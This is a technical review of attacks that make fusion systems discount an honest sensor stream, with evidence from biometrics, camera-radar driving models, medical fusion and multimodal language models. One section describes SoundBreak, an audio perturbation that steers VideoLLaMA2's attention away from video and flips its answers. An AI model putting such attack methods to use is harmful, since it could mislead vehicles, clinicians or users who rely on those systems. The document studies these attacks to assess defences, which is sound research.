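This rule corrects the score for small changes but does not fit fusion well. The penalty for rejecting an input shrinks as the change grows, because a large change often makes correct classification impossible. A suppression attacker may use heavy noise that the honest stream still classifies correctly, and the rule would then give little or no penalty for rejecting that stream. In a fused system, the harm depends on what replaces the rejected stream.

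For two-class problems, *ATRO* (2020) sets a fixed penalty for rejection between 0 and ½. At 0 the classifier could reject all data without penalty, and at ½ or above it has no reason to reject, since random guessing has an average loss of ½. In fusion, the corresponding penalty is the chance that the remaining stream is wrong. That chance might average 0.1 over ordinary driving, but an attacker can raise it to 1 by choosing a moment when the remaining stream is wrong.

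The scoring argument applies only when engineers score a stream by itself and then put it into a fused system. A test that scored the fused decision would count the car driving past the stop sign as an error. The measure also does not apply directly to a system that reduces weights gradually and never rejects anything.

### Poor fingerprints and faked traits

For at least two decades, biometrics researchers have treated signal quality as something an adversary can exploit. Wein and Baveja (2005), in *Using fingerprint image quality to improve the identification performance*, studied the US-VISIT programme, which compared travellers' fingerprints with government records. They modelled identification as a game in two settings, one where the government checks visa applicants against existing visa holders to detect fraud and one where it checks arriving visitors against a watchlist of criminals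 and suspected terrorists.

Route Fifty's *Scientists say U.S. Visit can be hoodwinked* (2005) reports scientists' estimate that the system had about a 53% chance of detecting someone with poor-quality fingerprints. Wein estimated that 5% of the public and 10% of the people on the watchlist had such prints, because of genetics or hard labour. An organisation that knows this can choose to send people with poor-quality prints.

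Poor prints make the matcher miss a true match, but this is not suppression because the game has no second stream to take over. The assumption that the adversary may choose a signal's quality does carry over to fusion. The remedy in the paper's title is to make better use of quality, so the work does not support ignoring it.

Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, modelled an impostor who fakes one trait. Their rule compares how probable a pair of match scores is for a genuine user with how probable it is for an impostor. They gave the faked trait a "fake strength" α and set its average score to

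μ_F = αμ_G + (1 − α)μ_I,

where μ_G and μ_I are the average scores of genuine users and impostors. The other trait kept an ordinary impostor's score. Using face and fingerprint scores from 517 people, they found in preliminary experiments that the rule can be highly vulnerable to a fake of only one trait, even at low strength. The scores of the fakes were simulated, because suitable data on real ones did not exist.

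The trait that the impostor leaves alone is an honest stream, since its low score correctly indicates a stranger. The faked trait overcame it even though the impostor had not degraded it, and the rule had no quality weights to exploit. A quality-weighted rule would also let the impostor reduce the honest trait's influence by degrading it. Under the formula that Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues used for fingerprints and signatures, a share β of the final score comes from the better-quality trait alone. Suppose an impostor presents a fake fingerprint at 0.9 of the quality scale and scrawls a signature at 0.1. Then β is 0.8, so 80% of the score rests on the fake alone. If the signature were also at 0.9, β would be zero and the whole score would depend on both traits.

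That calculation shows what the formula permits, but there appears to be no published experiment in which an impostor degrades one trait while faking another. *Biometric system design under zero and non-zero effort attacks* (2013) helps explain the gap. To its authors' knowledge, earlier studies of sample quality had covered only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own traits and hope for a match. The skilled signature forgers in the test by Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues were a partial exception.

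The 2013 framework combined quality with liveness measures, which estimate how likely a sample is to be fake. On a database of fake fingerprints, it reduced the baseline system's error by about 56% under both kinds of attack. The test used a single trait, so a drop in one trait's quality could not shift influence to another.

There is also some evidence against this view. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier work in which multimodal systems proved quite robust to users who cooperated poorly or disguised themselves, for example with glasses or a beard. They discuss this separately from faked traits, so it does not show what happens when such an impostor also fakes a trait.

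### Making a language model ignore the video

Multimodal language models, which take in text together with images, audio or video, usually have no explicit reliability weight. Attention, which determines how strongly each piece of the input influences each step of the computation, plays a similar role. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that an attacker might suppress attention to "critical benign features" and so derail the model's reasoning.

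Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SoundBreak*, tested an attack of this kind on VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about video with sound. They altered only the audio, optimising the change to reduce the model's attention to the video. The attack flipped 18.72% of the answers that the model had originally got right on a multiple-choice benchmark. An attack that distorted the output of the model's audio encoder, which turns sound into numerical features, flipped 89.12%, and one that increased attention to the altered audio flipped 56.21%.

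The 18.72% figure is weak support for a suppression threat. Randomising the attention pattern flipped 17.24%, so steering attention away from the video added little on this measure, although targeting only the model's middle layers flipped 27.92%. The altered audio may also have misled the model directly, regardless of its effect on attention. The paper also reports that manipulating attention to video lowered accuracy by only 0.036. If that refers to the same test, it conflicts with the flip rate, which would imply a drop of at least 0.13 from the original accuracy of 0.956.

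The route also differs from a suppression attack on a fused sensor system because the attacker changes the stream that gains influence and leaves the truthful one alone. Hussain and colleagues had full access to the model's internals and applied the changes digitally. They measured transfer to other models for only one attack, and it rarely worked on those models. However, they observed that wrong answers can look as confident as correct ones. Under a combined attack that flipped 96.03% of answers, average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so a person relying on it would have little warning that the answers had become unreliable.

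### No direct test exists

No published experiment appears to degrade only the honest stream of an uncertainty-weighted system while the other stream is wrong. The closest designs degrade one stream and leave the other intact. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) combined a sound waveform with a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. Both weights stayed near 0.5 on clean data. Adding noise to the waveform 0.6 seconds into the recording shifted weight to the spectrogram, and adding noise to the spectrogram shifted it to the waveform. The researchers had trained the model on noisy examples.

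*Uncertainty-Weighted Fusion of Image and Synthetic Event for Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) masked part of one stream's internal features, and the weight moved to the other stream by an amount that grew with the masking. In both cases the researchers could reasonably treat the shift as correct, because the stream that gained weight was intact. A shift towards a wrong stream would be an error, and neither experiment would have revealed it. The weight also does not always shift. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), weighting by confidence did no better than equal weighting when one stream failed, because the failed stream's confidence stayed high.

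| Study | Weights follow apparent reliability | Researchers degrade one stream and leave the other alone | The other stream is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* | Yes | Yes, with noise | No |
| *Uncertainty-Weighted Fusion of Image and Synthetic Event for Video Anomaly Detection* | Yes | Yes, by masking features | No |
| Akhtar and colleagues | No | No, they simulate a fake of one trait | Yes, the faked trait |
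| Hussain and colleagues | No, the model uses attention | No, they alter the audio to draw attention from the video | Not tested separately |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | No fusion | One model only, with its label unchanged | No other stream |

The gap may reflect where researchers have looked more than how well such an attack would work. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception published between 2019 and 2025 and found that only a small number examined the fusion layer. Their simulation attacked two sensors together so that both appeared to confirm a phantom object, which left no honest sensor to suppress.

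The missing experiment could be done with existing techniques. Researchers could take an existing fused classifier and select the inputs on which one stream is wrong but the other stream and the fused answer are right. They would then raise the correct stream's uncertainty, check that its label had not changed, and count how many fused answers flipped, with a fixed-weight version as the control. They would also need to report how often such inputs occur. If the other stream is wrong on 3% of inputs, suppression cannot flip more than 3% of the fused answers unless the attacker corrupts that stream too.

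## The case for discounting a doubtful sensor anyway

A designer could accept that suppression is possible and still keep adaptive weights. Dirt, wear and bad weather degrade sensors whether or not anyone attacks them, and a system with fixed weights can't adjust. Whether adaptive weights are worth the risk depends on how much damage bad data from a sensor does at full weight and how well the system works without that sensor.

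### What a fixed weight costs

A corrupted sensor left at full weight can destroy almost all of a detector's accuracy. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* reports an attack on an object detector trained on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. The detector combined a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. Its average precision for cars, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, was 93.5 on unaltered data. A small optimised change to the LiDAR map alone cut that to 1.58.

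Ordinary noise does less damage, but it can still make fusion worse than a single sensor. *Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested several fusion methods on CREMA-D, a set of recordings in which actors express emotions through voice and face. On unaltered data, late fusion with fixed weights recognised the emotion 61.81% of the time, against 58.67% for a model that used the sound alone. When the researchers added moderate noise to half of the streams, fixed-weight fusion fell to 49.84% and the sound-only model to 54.66%, so a designer would have done better to leave out the video under those conditions.

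A system also rarely knows why a stream has degraded. Dust on a lens and deliberate interference can produce much the same blurred image, and in most cases the sensible response to either is to rely on the sensors that still work. Suppose a camera looks doubtful and disagrees with the radar on 1,000 occasions, and the camera is wrong on 900 of them. Discounting the camera is right 900 times, and trusting it is right 100 times. If there are also 100 suppression attacks, each timed for a moment when the radar is wrong, discounting the camera is still right 900 times out of 1,100, and trusting it is right 200 times. The two policies would be right equally often only if there were 800 attacks.

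This argument weights every error equally. An attacker who can choose when to cause an error will choose a moment when it leads to a crash, so 100 attacks could do more harm than 900 dirty lenses. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that have frequent natural faults and few attackers.

### The condition under which adaptive weights help

Researchers have also tried to prove that adaptive weights help. The starting point is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. For a classifier it is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (2024), a survey, gives an upper bound on the expected loss of a late-fusion model:

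expected loss ≤ Σ E[wₘ] · Lₘ + Σ Cov(wₘ, lₘ) + remainder.

Here wₘ is the weight of stream m, lₘ is its loss on a given input, and Lₘ is its average loss on the training data. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises.

The main part of the bound uses the fact that, with the usual loss functions and weights that add up to one, the loss of a weighted combination is never more than the weighted average of the separate losses. The average of wₘlₘ, a stream's weight times its loss, equals the average weight times the average loss, plus the covariance of the weight and the loss. A fixed weight has zero covariance with the loss, so an adaptive weight with the same average gives a smaller upper bound if it tends to fall when the stream's loss rises.

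Suppose the camera has a loss of 0.2 on half of the inputs (type A) and 2.0 on the other half (type B), while a second sensor has a loss of 2.0 on type A and 0.2 on type B.

| Weighting | Camera's weight, type A | Camera's weight, type B | Sum of covariances | Bound on average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Adaptive | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.54 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive, camera suppressed on type A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.10 |
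| Adaptive, camera suppressed harder on type A | 0.05 | 0.2 | +0.14 | 1.24 |

Adaptive weighting halves the bound. A suppression attack on type A inputs lowers the camera's weight where its loss is low, so the weight no longer tracks the loss. If the attack lowers the weight to 0.2, the benefit disappears, and at 0.05 the bound is worse than with fixed weights.

The table assumes the attacker reaches every type A input. If the attacker reaches only 1% of them and cuts the camera's weight to 0.2, the average bound rises from 0.56 to about 0.57, and the covariance stays negative. On each attacked input, though, the bound rises from 0.56 to 1.64. The theorem covers averages over data like the training data, so a system can satisfy it comfortably and still fail whenever someone attacks.

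Some suppression attacks violate the condition in a less obvious place, the remaining stream, which gains weight while its own loss is high. The honest stream still satisfies the condition, because flattening its probabilities lowers its weight and raises its loss. For example, its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69 if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Cao and colleagues make this explicit with a second condition: a stream's weight should also rise with the losses of the other streams. For two streams, the part of their bound that depends on the weights is

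½ Σ [Cov(wₘ, lₘ) − Cov(wₘ, lⱼ)],

where j is the stream other than m. If the two weights add up to one, the second condition only restates the first from the other stream's side. With three or more streams it is a separate requirement.

Their method is designed to meet both conditions. A small network estimates the probability that each stream assigns to the correct class. A stream's score is this estimate plus the other streams' share of the total estimated loss. The method then scales down the score of the stream with the flatter probabilities, and a softmax converts the scores into weights.

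This method can give either a right or a wrong answer in the ten-class example above, where the attacked honest stream gives the right class a probability of 0.50 and the remaining stream gives a wrong class 0.90. The flatness adjustment halves the honest stream's score. If the small network correctly estimates that the remaining stream gives the right class only 0.09, the honest stream still gets a weight of 0.58, and the fused answer is right. If the network instead estimates 0.90, because the remaining stream looks confident, the honest stream's weight is 0.19 and the fused answer is wrong. The honest stream is identical in both cases, so the protection comes from an accurate estimate of the remaining stream's error, which is hard to get at run time because the true class is unknown.

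In experiments, the condition often seems to fail even without an attacker. Cao and colleagues trained 50 models for each weighting strategy and counted how many had covariances that lowered the bound. They report that more than 50% did on unaltered data when the weights depended only on each stream's own estimated confidence, so a substantial minority of models may have gained nothing from adaptive weights. The other components of their method increased the share of models that lowered the bound.

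Their accuracy figures are uneven too. NYU Depth V2 contains colour and depth images of indoor scenes. QMF, in the table below, is a 2023 method that also weights streams by uncertainty, based on a generalisation bound.

| Method | CREMA-D, no noise | CREMA-D, heavy noise | NYU Depth V2, no noise | NYU Depth V2, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, fixed weights | 61.81% | 39.15% | 70.03% | 60.55% |
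| Trusted Multi-View Classification | 59.15% | 46.79% | 70.40% | 50.61% |
| QMF | 63.04% | 41.60% | 69.54% | 60.18% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 63.31% | 47.84% | 71.37% | 62.56% |

On CREMA-D, every adaptive method beat fixed weights under heavy noise. On NYU Depth V2, Trusted Multi-View Classification, which fuses streams with Dempster's rule, scored about ten points below fixed weights, and QMF did no better than fixed weights. These results come from the inventors' own runs of rival methods, so their method's lead deserves some caution, but they had no obvious reason to favor fixed weights. When they varied the noise over time on CREMA-D, their method's lead over fixed weights shrank to 0.6 points.

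### How much a system loses by ignoring a sensor

As in the distance example, suppression can do only limited damage, unlike direct corruption, because a system that completely ignores one stream can do no worse than the remaining streams do without it. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* measures this limit directly by training two-stream models that leave out the attacked stream. It calls these models an oracle because they amount to knowing in advance which stream to ignore.

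Besides KITTI, they used EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos labelled with actions, and CMU-MOSI, a set of filmed movie reviews labelled by sentiment. For each task, the table shows which stream's removal hurt performance the most.

| Task | All three streams, unaltered | That stream left out | That stream attacked, simple fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cars (KITTI) | 93.5 | 90.4, without the camera image | 14.3 |
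| Recognising actions (EPIC-Kitchens) | 30.2% | 21.9%, without video frames | 0.0% |
| Positive or negative review (CMU-MOSI) | 79.82% | 69.82%, without text | 39.50% |

Ignoring a stream lowered scores by 3 to 10 points, while trusting an attacked one lowered them by 30 to 79. On KITTI, ignoring a stream can do very little harm because the three streams carry nearly the same information. A detector that used only the camera image scored 92.9 for cars.

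The ceiling is an average, but an attacker can choose the inputs. On EPIC-Kitchens, leaving out the video frames lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, so the three-stream model must have been right and the two-stream model wrong on at least 8.3% of the clips. Suppressing the video would succeed on those clips, which make up more than a quarter of the clips the three-stream model got right. The oracle models were also trained from the start to work without the missing stream. A deployed system may not have been, and a network that has always had all three streams may perform worse when its weights shift during use.

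Redundancy can limit the damage even with fixed weights. In a separate test on short action videos, the researchers treated several frames as separate streams and attacked one. Late fusion by simple averaging fell from 72.4% to 46.9% with two frames, but only from 73.5% to 67.0% with five. Early fusion of five frames fell from 70.9% to 22.5%, probably because the altered frame influenced how the network processed the others. A designer with enough similar streams can get much of the protection without reliability weights for an attacker to exploit. However, frames from one video are far more alike than camera and radar data, so this option may not carry over to most vehicles.

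### Learning to leave out the odd stream

The same 2021 study proposed a fusion method that discounts a stream when it is inconsistent with the others. A small "odd-one-out" network takes the features of all k streams and outputs k + 1 probabilities, one for each stream being the altered one and one for no alteration. The fusion layer contains k + 1 small networks, k that each leave out a different stream and one that combines them all. The layer's output is the sum of their results, weighted by the odd-one-out probabilities. If the probability that the LiDAR map is altered is 95%, the fusion network that leaves out the LiDAR map gets 95% of the weight.

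During training, the researchers attacked each stream in turn, teaching the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked stream and the fusion layer to give the right answer. They left the networks that extract features from each stream unchanged, so on KITTI they trained only about 3.3% of the model's parameters. Performance on unaltered data stayed close to that of ordinary fusion on all three tasks.

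Under attack, car detection scored between 85.1 and 89.8 depending on the attacked stream, within about 5 points of the oracle models. Gains over the best earlier robust methods ranged from 7.8 to 25.2 points on EPIC-Kitchens and from 19.7 to 48.2 on KITTI. For CMU-MOSI, the abstract gives a range of 1.6 to 6.7 points, though the smallest gain in the results table is 2.55.

The odd-one-out network was less accurate where the streams had less in common. It correctly recognised 96.2% of unaltered KITTI inputs but only 66.8% of unaltered EPIC-Kitchens clips, so it wrongly singled out a stream in a third of those clips. Overall accuracy on the unaltered clips was still 31.4%, against 30.2% for simple fusion, which supports the designers' view that discounting a good sensor by mistake usually does little harm. But because the network already makes this mistake, an attacker on such data would only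 have to cause it at a chosen moment.

The researchers tested the method against attackers with full knowledge of the model, including the odd-one-out network. They also tried attacks transferred from single-stream models, attacks on the extracted features, and attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer. All of these altered one stream and left the others clean. In that setting, making the altered stream look suspicious helps the defender, because the model then relies on the clean streams.

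None of the attacks was designed to make the odd-one-out network reject a stream whose own answer was still right, and none altered two streams at once. The strongest attack was optimised through the whole model to maximise the final error, so it could in principle have led the network to reject a clean stream. The researchers did not report how often that happened. They proposed attacks on several streams at once, and attacks in the physical world, as future work.

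### Camera and radar do not matter equally

A more recent test shows that the ceiling can differ greatly between two sensors in the same car. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances across the scene.

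The researchers altered one sensor's data at a time, without using knowledge of the models' internals. For the camera, they simulated three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur, and a lens distortion that magnifies or shrinks part of the image. For the radar, they shifted the measured depths, removed points, or added false ones. They tested each alteration at three strengths.

The table gives mean average precision, which averages detection scores over object types and ranges from 0 to 1. Only the percentage changes are comparable between the camera and radar experiments, because the models' scores on unaltered data differ between the two, for reasons the researchers do not explain.

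| Alteration | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral blur, weakest setting | 0.363 to 0.338 (−7%) | 0.473 to 0.444 (−6%) |
| Vertical motion blur, weakest setting | 0.363 to 0.290 (−20%) | 0.473 to 0.407 (−14%) |
| Vertical motion blur, strongest setting | 0.363 to 0.272 (−25%) | 0.473 to 0.354 (−25%) |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.380 to 0.370 (−3%) | 0.575 to 0.559 (−3%) |
| False radar points added, 50% of the original number | 0.380 to 0.372 (−2%) | 0.575 to 0.537 (−7%) |
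| Radar depths wrong by 200% | 0.380 to 0.365 (−4%) | 0.575 to 0.530 (−8%) |

At the strongest setting, all eight camera alterations lowered both detectors' scores by 21% to 26%. The losses all stop at about the same level, perhaps because the researchers altered only the front camera's images and the other cameras could still contribute. If so, altering every camera's images would do more damage. The small radar effects are close to the measurement noise. Adding 10% false points slightly raised both detectors' scores, to 0.386 and 0.582.

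Distance estimation suffered more. The weakest vertical motion blur raised the average error by 37% to 251%, depending on the model. The researchers quote the 251% figure for depth estimation as a whole, but it is the result for Cam&mmWave, the worst-affected model. Removing 70% of the radar points raised the error by at most about 4%, and even a 200% error in the radar depths raised it by only 13% to 21%.

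The researchers attribute the difference to how the models use each sensor. Camera images are dense and supply most of the information, while radar returns are sparse. The detectors typically propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They also give low-confidence radar points less weight, and some can fall back almost entirely on the camera. The researchers think this filtering is one reason the radar attacks had so little effect.

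The radar results give some support to discounting. CRN's performance fell more when 50% false points were added than when 70% of its real points were removed, so for that model bad radar data was worse than missing radar data. But filtering cannot fully explain the low sensitivity to radar attacks, because a system that barely uses its radar would be insensitive to them with or without a filter. Removing most of the points did little harm, which suggests that low reliance on radar is a large part of the explanation.

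An attacker therefore gains little by suppressing the radar in these models. Unless the remaining 30% of the points matter far more than the rest, making the radar look unreliable can lower a detector's average score by only a few per cent. Radar may contribute much more than average in darkness and fog, which it handles better than cameras do.

The camera is the sensor worth suppressing, but the experiments do not measure that attack. Blur removes detail that the models need, and most of these models merge features before they produce any answer from the camera alone, so the results do not show whether the camera's own prediction would have stayed right. More importantly, the models do not adjust the camera's weight to its apparent quality. Their camera results measure what happens when degraded data keeps its full influence, which is the failure that adaptive weights are supposed to fix.

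### The proposed remedy and its missing test

The same researchers propose adding such weights. The system would estimate the uncertainty of the camera and the radar separately and measure how well the two agree. A learned gate would turn these signals into two weights that add up to one, possibly with a different pair for each region of the scene. Under severe degradation, the system could switch to a path that relies mainly on either the camera or the radar. The researchers present these as design ideas, which they have neither built nor evaluated.

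One of their suggestions for training uses the weight-and-loss condition as a target. For each training example, they would compute the loss L of the camera path, the radar path and the fused path, and train the gate to give each path a weight proportional to exp(−L/τ), where the constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour the best path. With τ = 1 and losses of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.6, the weights would be 0.54, 0.09 and 0.37. In principle, a gate trained this way would learn to keep giving a high weight to a noisy camera that is still right, because the camera's loss on such examples would be low.

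At run time the gate would have only the uncertainty and agreement signals, because computing the losses requires the true answer. The attacker can change those signals. One suggested measure of disagreement divides the difference between the two sensors' distances by the sum of their standard deviations. In the distance example, the attack reduces this measure from 6.7 to 3.3, just as it reduces the chi-squared statistic. The camera would therefore look worse while the conflict looked smaller.

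Adaptive weights would also make the camera a more useful target for suppression. In the current models, an attacker has to ruin the camera's data to remove its influence. In the proposed model, it might be enough to make good data look bad, leaving the car dependent on a radar that these models use mainly as a supplement. The harm would depend on how well the radar path performs alone, which the researchers did not measure. If it performs poorly, the limit on harm that makes discounting attractive on KITTI gives little protection here.

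This does not make fixed weights the better choice, because the camera results show that natural blur would keep causing large errors. But it does suggest that designers should check how well the weaker sensor performs before they let the system rely on it. For future evaluations, the researchers recommend a range of perturbation strengths, perturbations not used in training, and a check that the system relies less on an unreliable sensor. They do not mention the opposite error, abandoning a camera that is still right. Their design would make that error easy to count, because the camera has its own path and anyone with labelled test data can score its answers.

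## Does noise or occlusion really lower a sensor's weight?

The arguments that suppression is a threat and that adaptive weights are useful both depend on a stream losing weight when its data gets worse. The camera-radar tests cannot check this, because those models do not adjust the camera's weight to the quality of its data. The few studies that report or compare weights under damage give mixed results. Noise lowered the weight of some streams, barely changed that of others and raised that of one.

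### Noise in three kinds of medical data

Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, built a model that detects an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and 50 laboratory measurements. A separate network for each stream produces a Gaussian estimate, with a mean and a variance σ², of a hidden description of the patient. A second, smaller network then gives the stream a reliability weight r between 0 and 1. Fusion weights each stream in proportion to r/σ², its effective precision, where ordinary inverse-variance weighting would use 1/σ². A stream can therefore gain influence with no change in r if its estimated variance falls.

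The researchers trained the model on complete inputs and on inputs with whole streams missing, but never on the kinds of damage used in the test. They damaged one stream at a time, at three strengths. They blurred the X-rays and added noise to them, added noise to the ECGs, and mixed random numbers into the laboratory values. At the strongest setting, none of the original laboratory values remained. The table gives averages over the test patients for one trained model.

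| Stream | Measure | Unaltered | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | Reliability weight r | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0.107 |
| Laboratory values | Effective precision | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| ECG | Reliability weight r | 0.447 | 0.396 | 0.357 | 0.513 |
| ECG | Effective precision | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.230 |
| Chest X-ray | Reliability weight r | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.570 |
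| Chest X-ray | Effective precision | 0.566 | 0.571 | 0.576 | 0.590 |

Dividing each stream's average by the total for all three gives a rough fusion weight. The weight of the laboratory values fell from about 17% to 4%, as both arguments assume. But suppression requires an honest stream, and this one was not honest because random numbers cannot support a correct answer. The model was right to ignore them, and doing so did not hurt its performance. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.758 on unaltered data, 0.769 with random laboratory values and 0.766 with none.

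Moderate noise cut the ECG's r by a fifth, but severe noise pushed it above its starting value. Severe noise also lowered the estimated variance, so the ECG's effective precision nearly doubled and its share of the fusion rose from about 15% to about 25%. Palo and colleagues call this a failure under strong degradation. They do not test the cause, but the reliability network receives only the estimated mean and variance, not the ECG itself. Severe noise may produce combinations of the two that never occurred in training, for which the network could raise or lower r.

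The higher weight did limited damage. Under severe noise, the model's AUROC was 0.745, above the 0.728 it reached without ECG, so the noisy recordings probably still held useful information. An attacker trying to suppress a useful stream by adding noise would have increased its influence instead.

The X-ray's weight rose slightly and its AUROC hardly moved, so this damage neither suppressed the stream nor corrupted it.

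In a second test, the same researchers predicted death within 48 hours from four data streams. The strongest damage set each internal feature to zero with a probability of one half and added noise. The reliability weight fell only for structured records, from 0.951 to 0.944. It rose from 0.915 to 0.922 for physiological time series, from 0.888 to 0.892 for text and from 0.887 to 0.888 for X-rays. The time series gained reliability even though damage to them and to the records harmed the predictions most. The estimated variances of the records, time series and text rose by 7% to 22%, which offset some of this. For the records, effective precision fell by only 5%.

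The weight did shift in the animal-sound study, where researchers had trained the model on noisy examples. A weight learned only from the main task may not respond to kinds of damage that were missing from its training data, but two studies of such different systems are weak evidence for a general rule.

### When confidence weighting changes nothing

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* tested late fusion on Reddit posts about climate, predicting whether a post would get high or low engagement. One classifier used the text and the other used data about the author and community. To simulate a failure, the paper rescaled and shifted one stream's features and added noise. It calls this an outage, although the stream still delivered data.

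They compared three fusion rules. The first averaged the two streams' probabilities equally. The second weighted each stream by its confidence, the probability of its more likely class. The third, competence gating, multiplied that confidence by a factor that shrinks as the incoming data drifts from reference data. To measure the drift, they trained another classifier to tell the two datasets apart. They ran the same comparison on messages from a Kyiv news channel and on the CMU-MOSI film reviews. The table gives error rates.

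| Condition | Equal weights | Confidence | Competence | Best single stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, unaltered | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.234 |
| Reddit, text degraded | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Reddit, author data degraded | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.240 | 0.234 |
| Kyiv channel, text degraded | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.482 | 0.345 |
| CMU-MOSI, language degraded | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

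The paper attributes the tie between equal and confidence weighting to a degraded stream staying confident while it is wrong. The tie is not evidence for this, because with two streams and two classes the two rules always choose the same class, even on unaltered data. When the streams disagree, the more confident one wins with or without the weighting, as it does with entropy weights.

The size of the error does support the paper's explanation. The intact author data alone had an error of 0.294, while the fused system had 0.450, so the author data was right and the fused answer wrong on at least 15.6% of the posts. Under equal weights, this can happen only if the degraded text favoured the wrong class and was more confident, meaning further from 50%, than the author data. The paper does not report each stream's confidence, which would show how often the degraded text was more confident.

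Competence gating did much better when the Reddit text failed. The paper says it does not hurt performance in clean conditions, but its figures show the error on unaltered Reddit data rising from 0.227 to 0.254. Gating also did not help when the Kyiv channel's text failed, even though the best single stream had an error of only 0.345. The paper describes the other stream there as weak and drifting. If so, the drift measure would have lowered both streams' weights.

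Competence gating would be the easier rule for a suppression attacker to exploit with crude changes, because it lowers a stream's weight when the data looks different, whether or not the classifier still answers correctly. However, the drift measure compares collections of inputs, so changing a single image or message would hardly affect it, and the attacker would have to keep up the interference.

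### Damage to one stream can lower the other's weight

A fusion rule can also discount the wrong stream. In *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) paired images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. They replaced the images of some digits, and the recordings of others, with clear samples of a different digit, which is direct corruption rather than noise.

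Credibility Weighted Mean, one of the methods they tested, uses a probability model with fixed parameters to calculate how much the fused prediction changes when one stream is left out. The larger the change, the more weight the stream gets. When they altered the audio, this method often treated the image as the corrupted stream. It showed a similar bias on indoor scenes, where it struggled to identify corruption in the colour image as opposed to the depth image. They attribute the bias to the fixed model, which cannot reassess reliability for each case.

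The method's accuracy on digits fell from 98.91% with no replacements to 70.51% when every example of the affected digits had a replaced stream. That loss of about 28 points is close to the share of examples with false audio, three digits in ten, as one would expect if the method followed the audio nearly every time. However, the paper does not give accuracy for each kind of replacement.

The formula may explain this. The method gives a stream more credibility the more the fused answer changes when that stream is left out. A recording of the wrong digit can change the answer a great deal, so it can gain credibility while the unaltered image loses weight. An attacker facing such a rule would not need to target the honest stream separately, because corrupting the other one would both distort the answer and lower the honest stream's weight.

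A version whose parameters adapt to each input held its accuracy at 97.04% under the same replacements. It was helped by an encoding of which data the researchers had corrupted. A deployed system might lack this information, though the researchers say such a system could estimate it from the data. The replacements also affected only certain digits, so a mismatch was a clue to the answer. With a different fusion rule and joint training, accuracy rose from 99.24% to 99.61% as the corruption increased.

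Large models can also stay confident when their data is altered. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that take video, audio and text together. It started with three streams that showed the same thing, such as a barking dog, and replaced one or more with content about something else. Even when all three were replaced, the models' confidence remained at roughly 60% to 100%. Some of that confidence may be justified, because each question let the model decline to answer, and declining was almost always right when all three streams were replaced. But when asked for a direct answer in that condition, VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 almost never declined, so they were right less than 20% of the time.

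### Uncertainty figures on different scales

Even when a stream's uncertainty rises, the effect on its weight depends on how that uncertainty compares with the other stream's. Lou and colleagues found that their camera and LiDAR uncertainties had different numerical ranges. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* that this mismatch is built into evidential fusion, the approach used in Trusted Multi-View Classification.

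For a stream with a total evidence of E over C classes, the uncertainty mass given earlier is u = C / (C + E). Now multiply every amount of evidence by the same factor t. The relative support for each class stays the same, but the uncertainty becomes

u = C / (C + tE),

which falls as t rises. Suppose one network gives three classes evidence of 8, 1 and 1, and another gives them 32, 4 and 4. Both favour the first class by eight to one, but their uncertainties are 0.23 and 0.07, so fusion trusts the second network more.

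Training does not remove this difference. Each network learns to give more evidence to the correct class and less to the others, but nothing in training makes ten units of evidence mean the same thing in two networks. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues fed the same features to networks of different depth and got clearly different uncertainties.

The scale of the evidence each network learns to output can affect how hard suppression is. In the earlier example with Dempster's rule, the honest view had 8 units of evidence for the right class and the other view had 3 for the wrong one, so an attacker had to push the honest view below 3. If the other network had learned to output three times as much evidence, its 9 units would have won without an attack. If it had learned to output a third as much, the attacker would have had to push the honest view below 1. An attacker who knows only the honest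 stream's network cannot tell which case applies.

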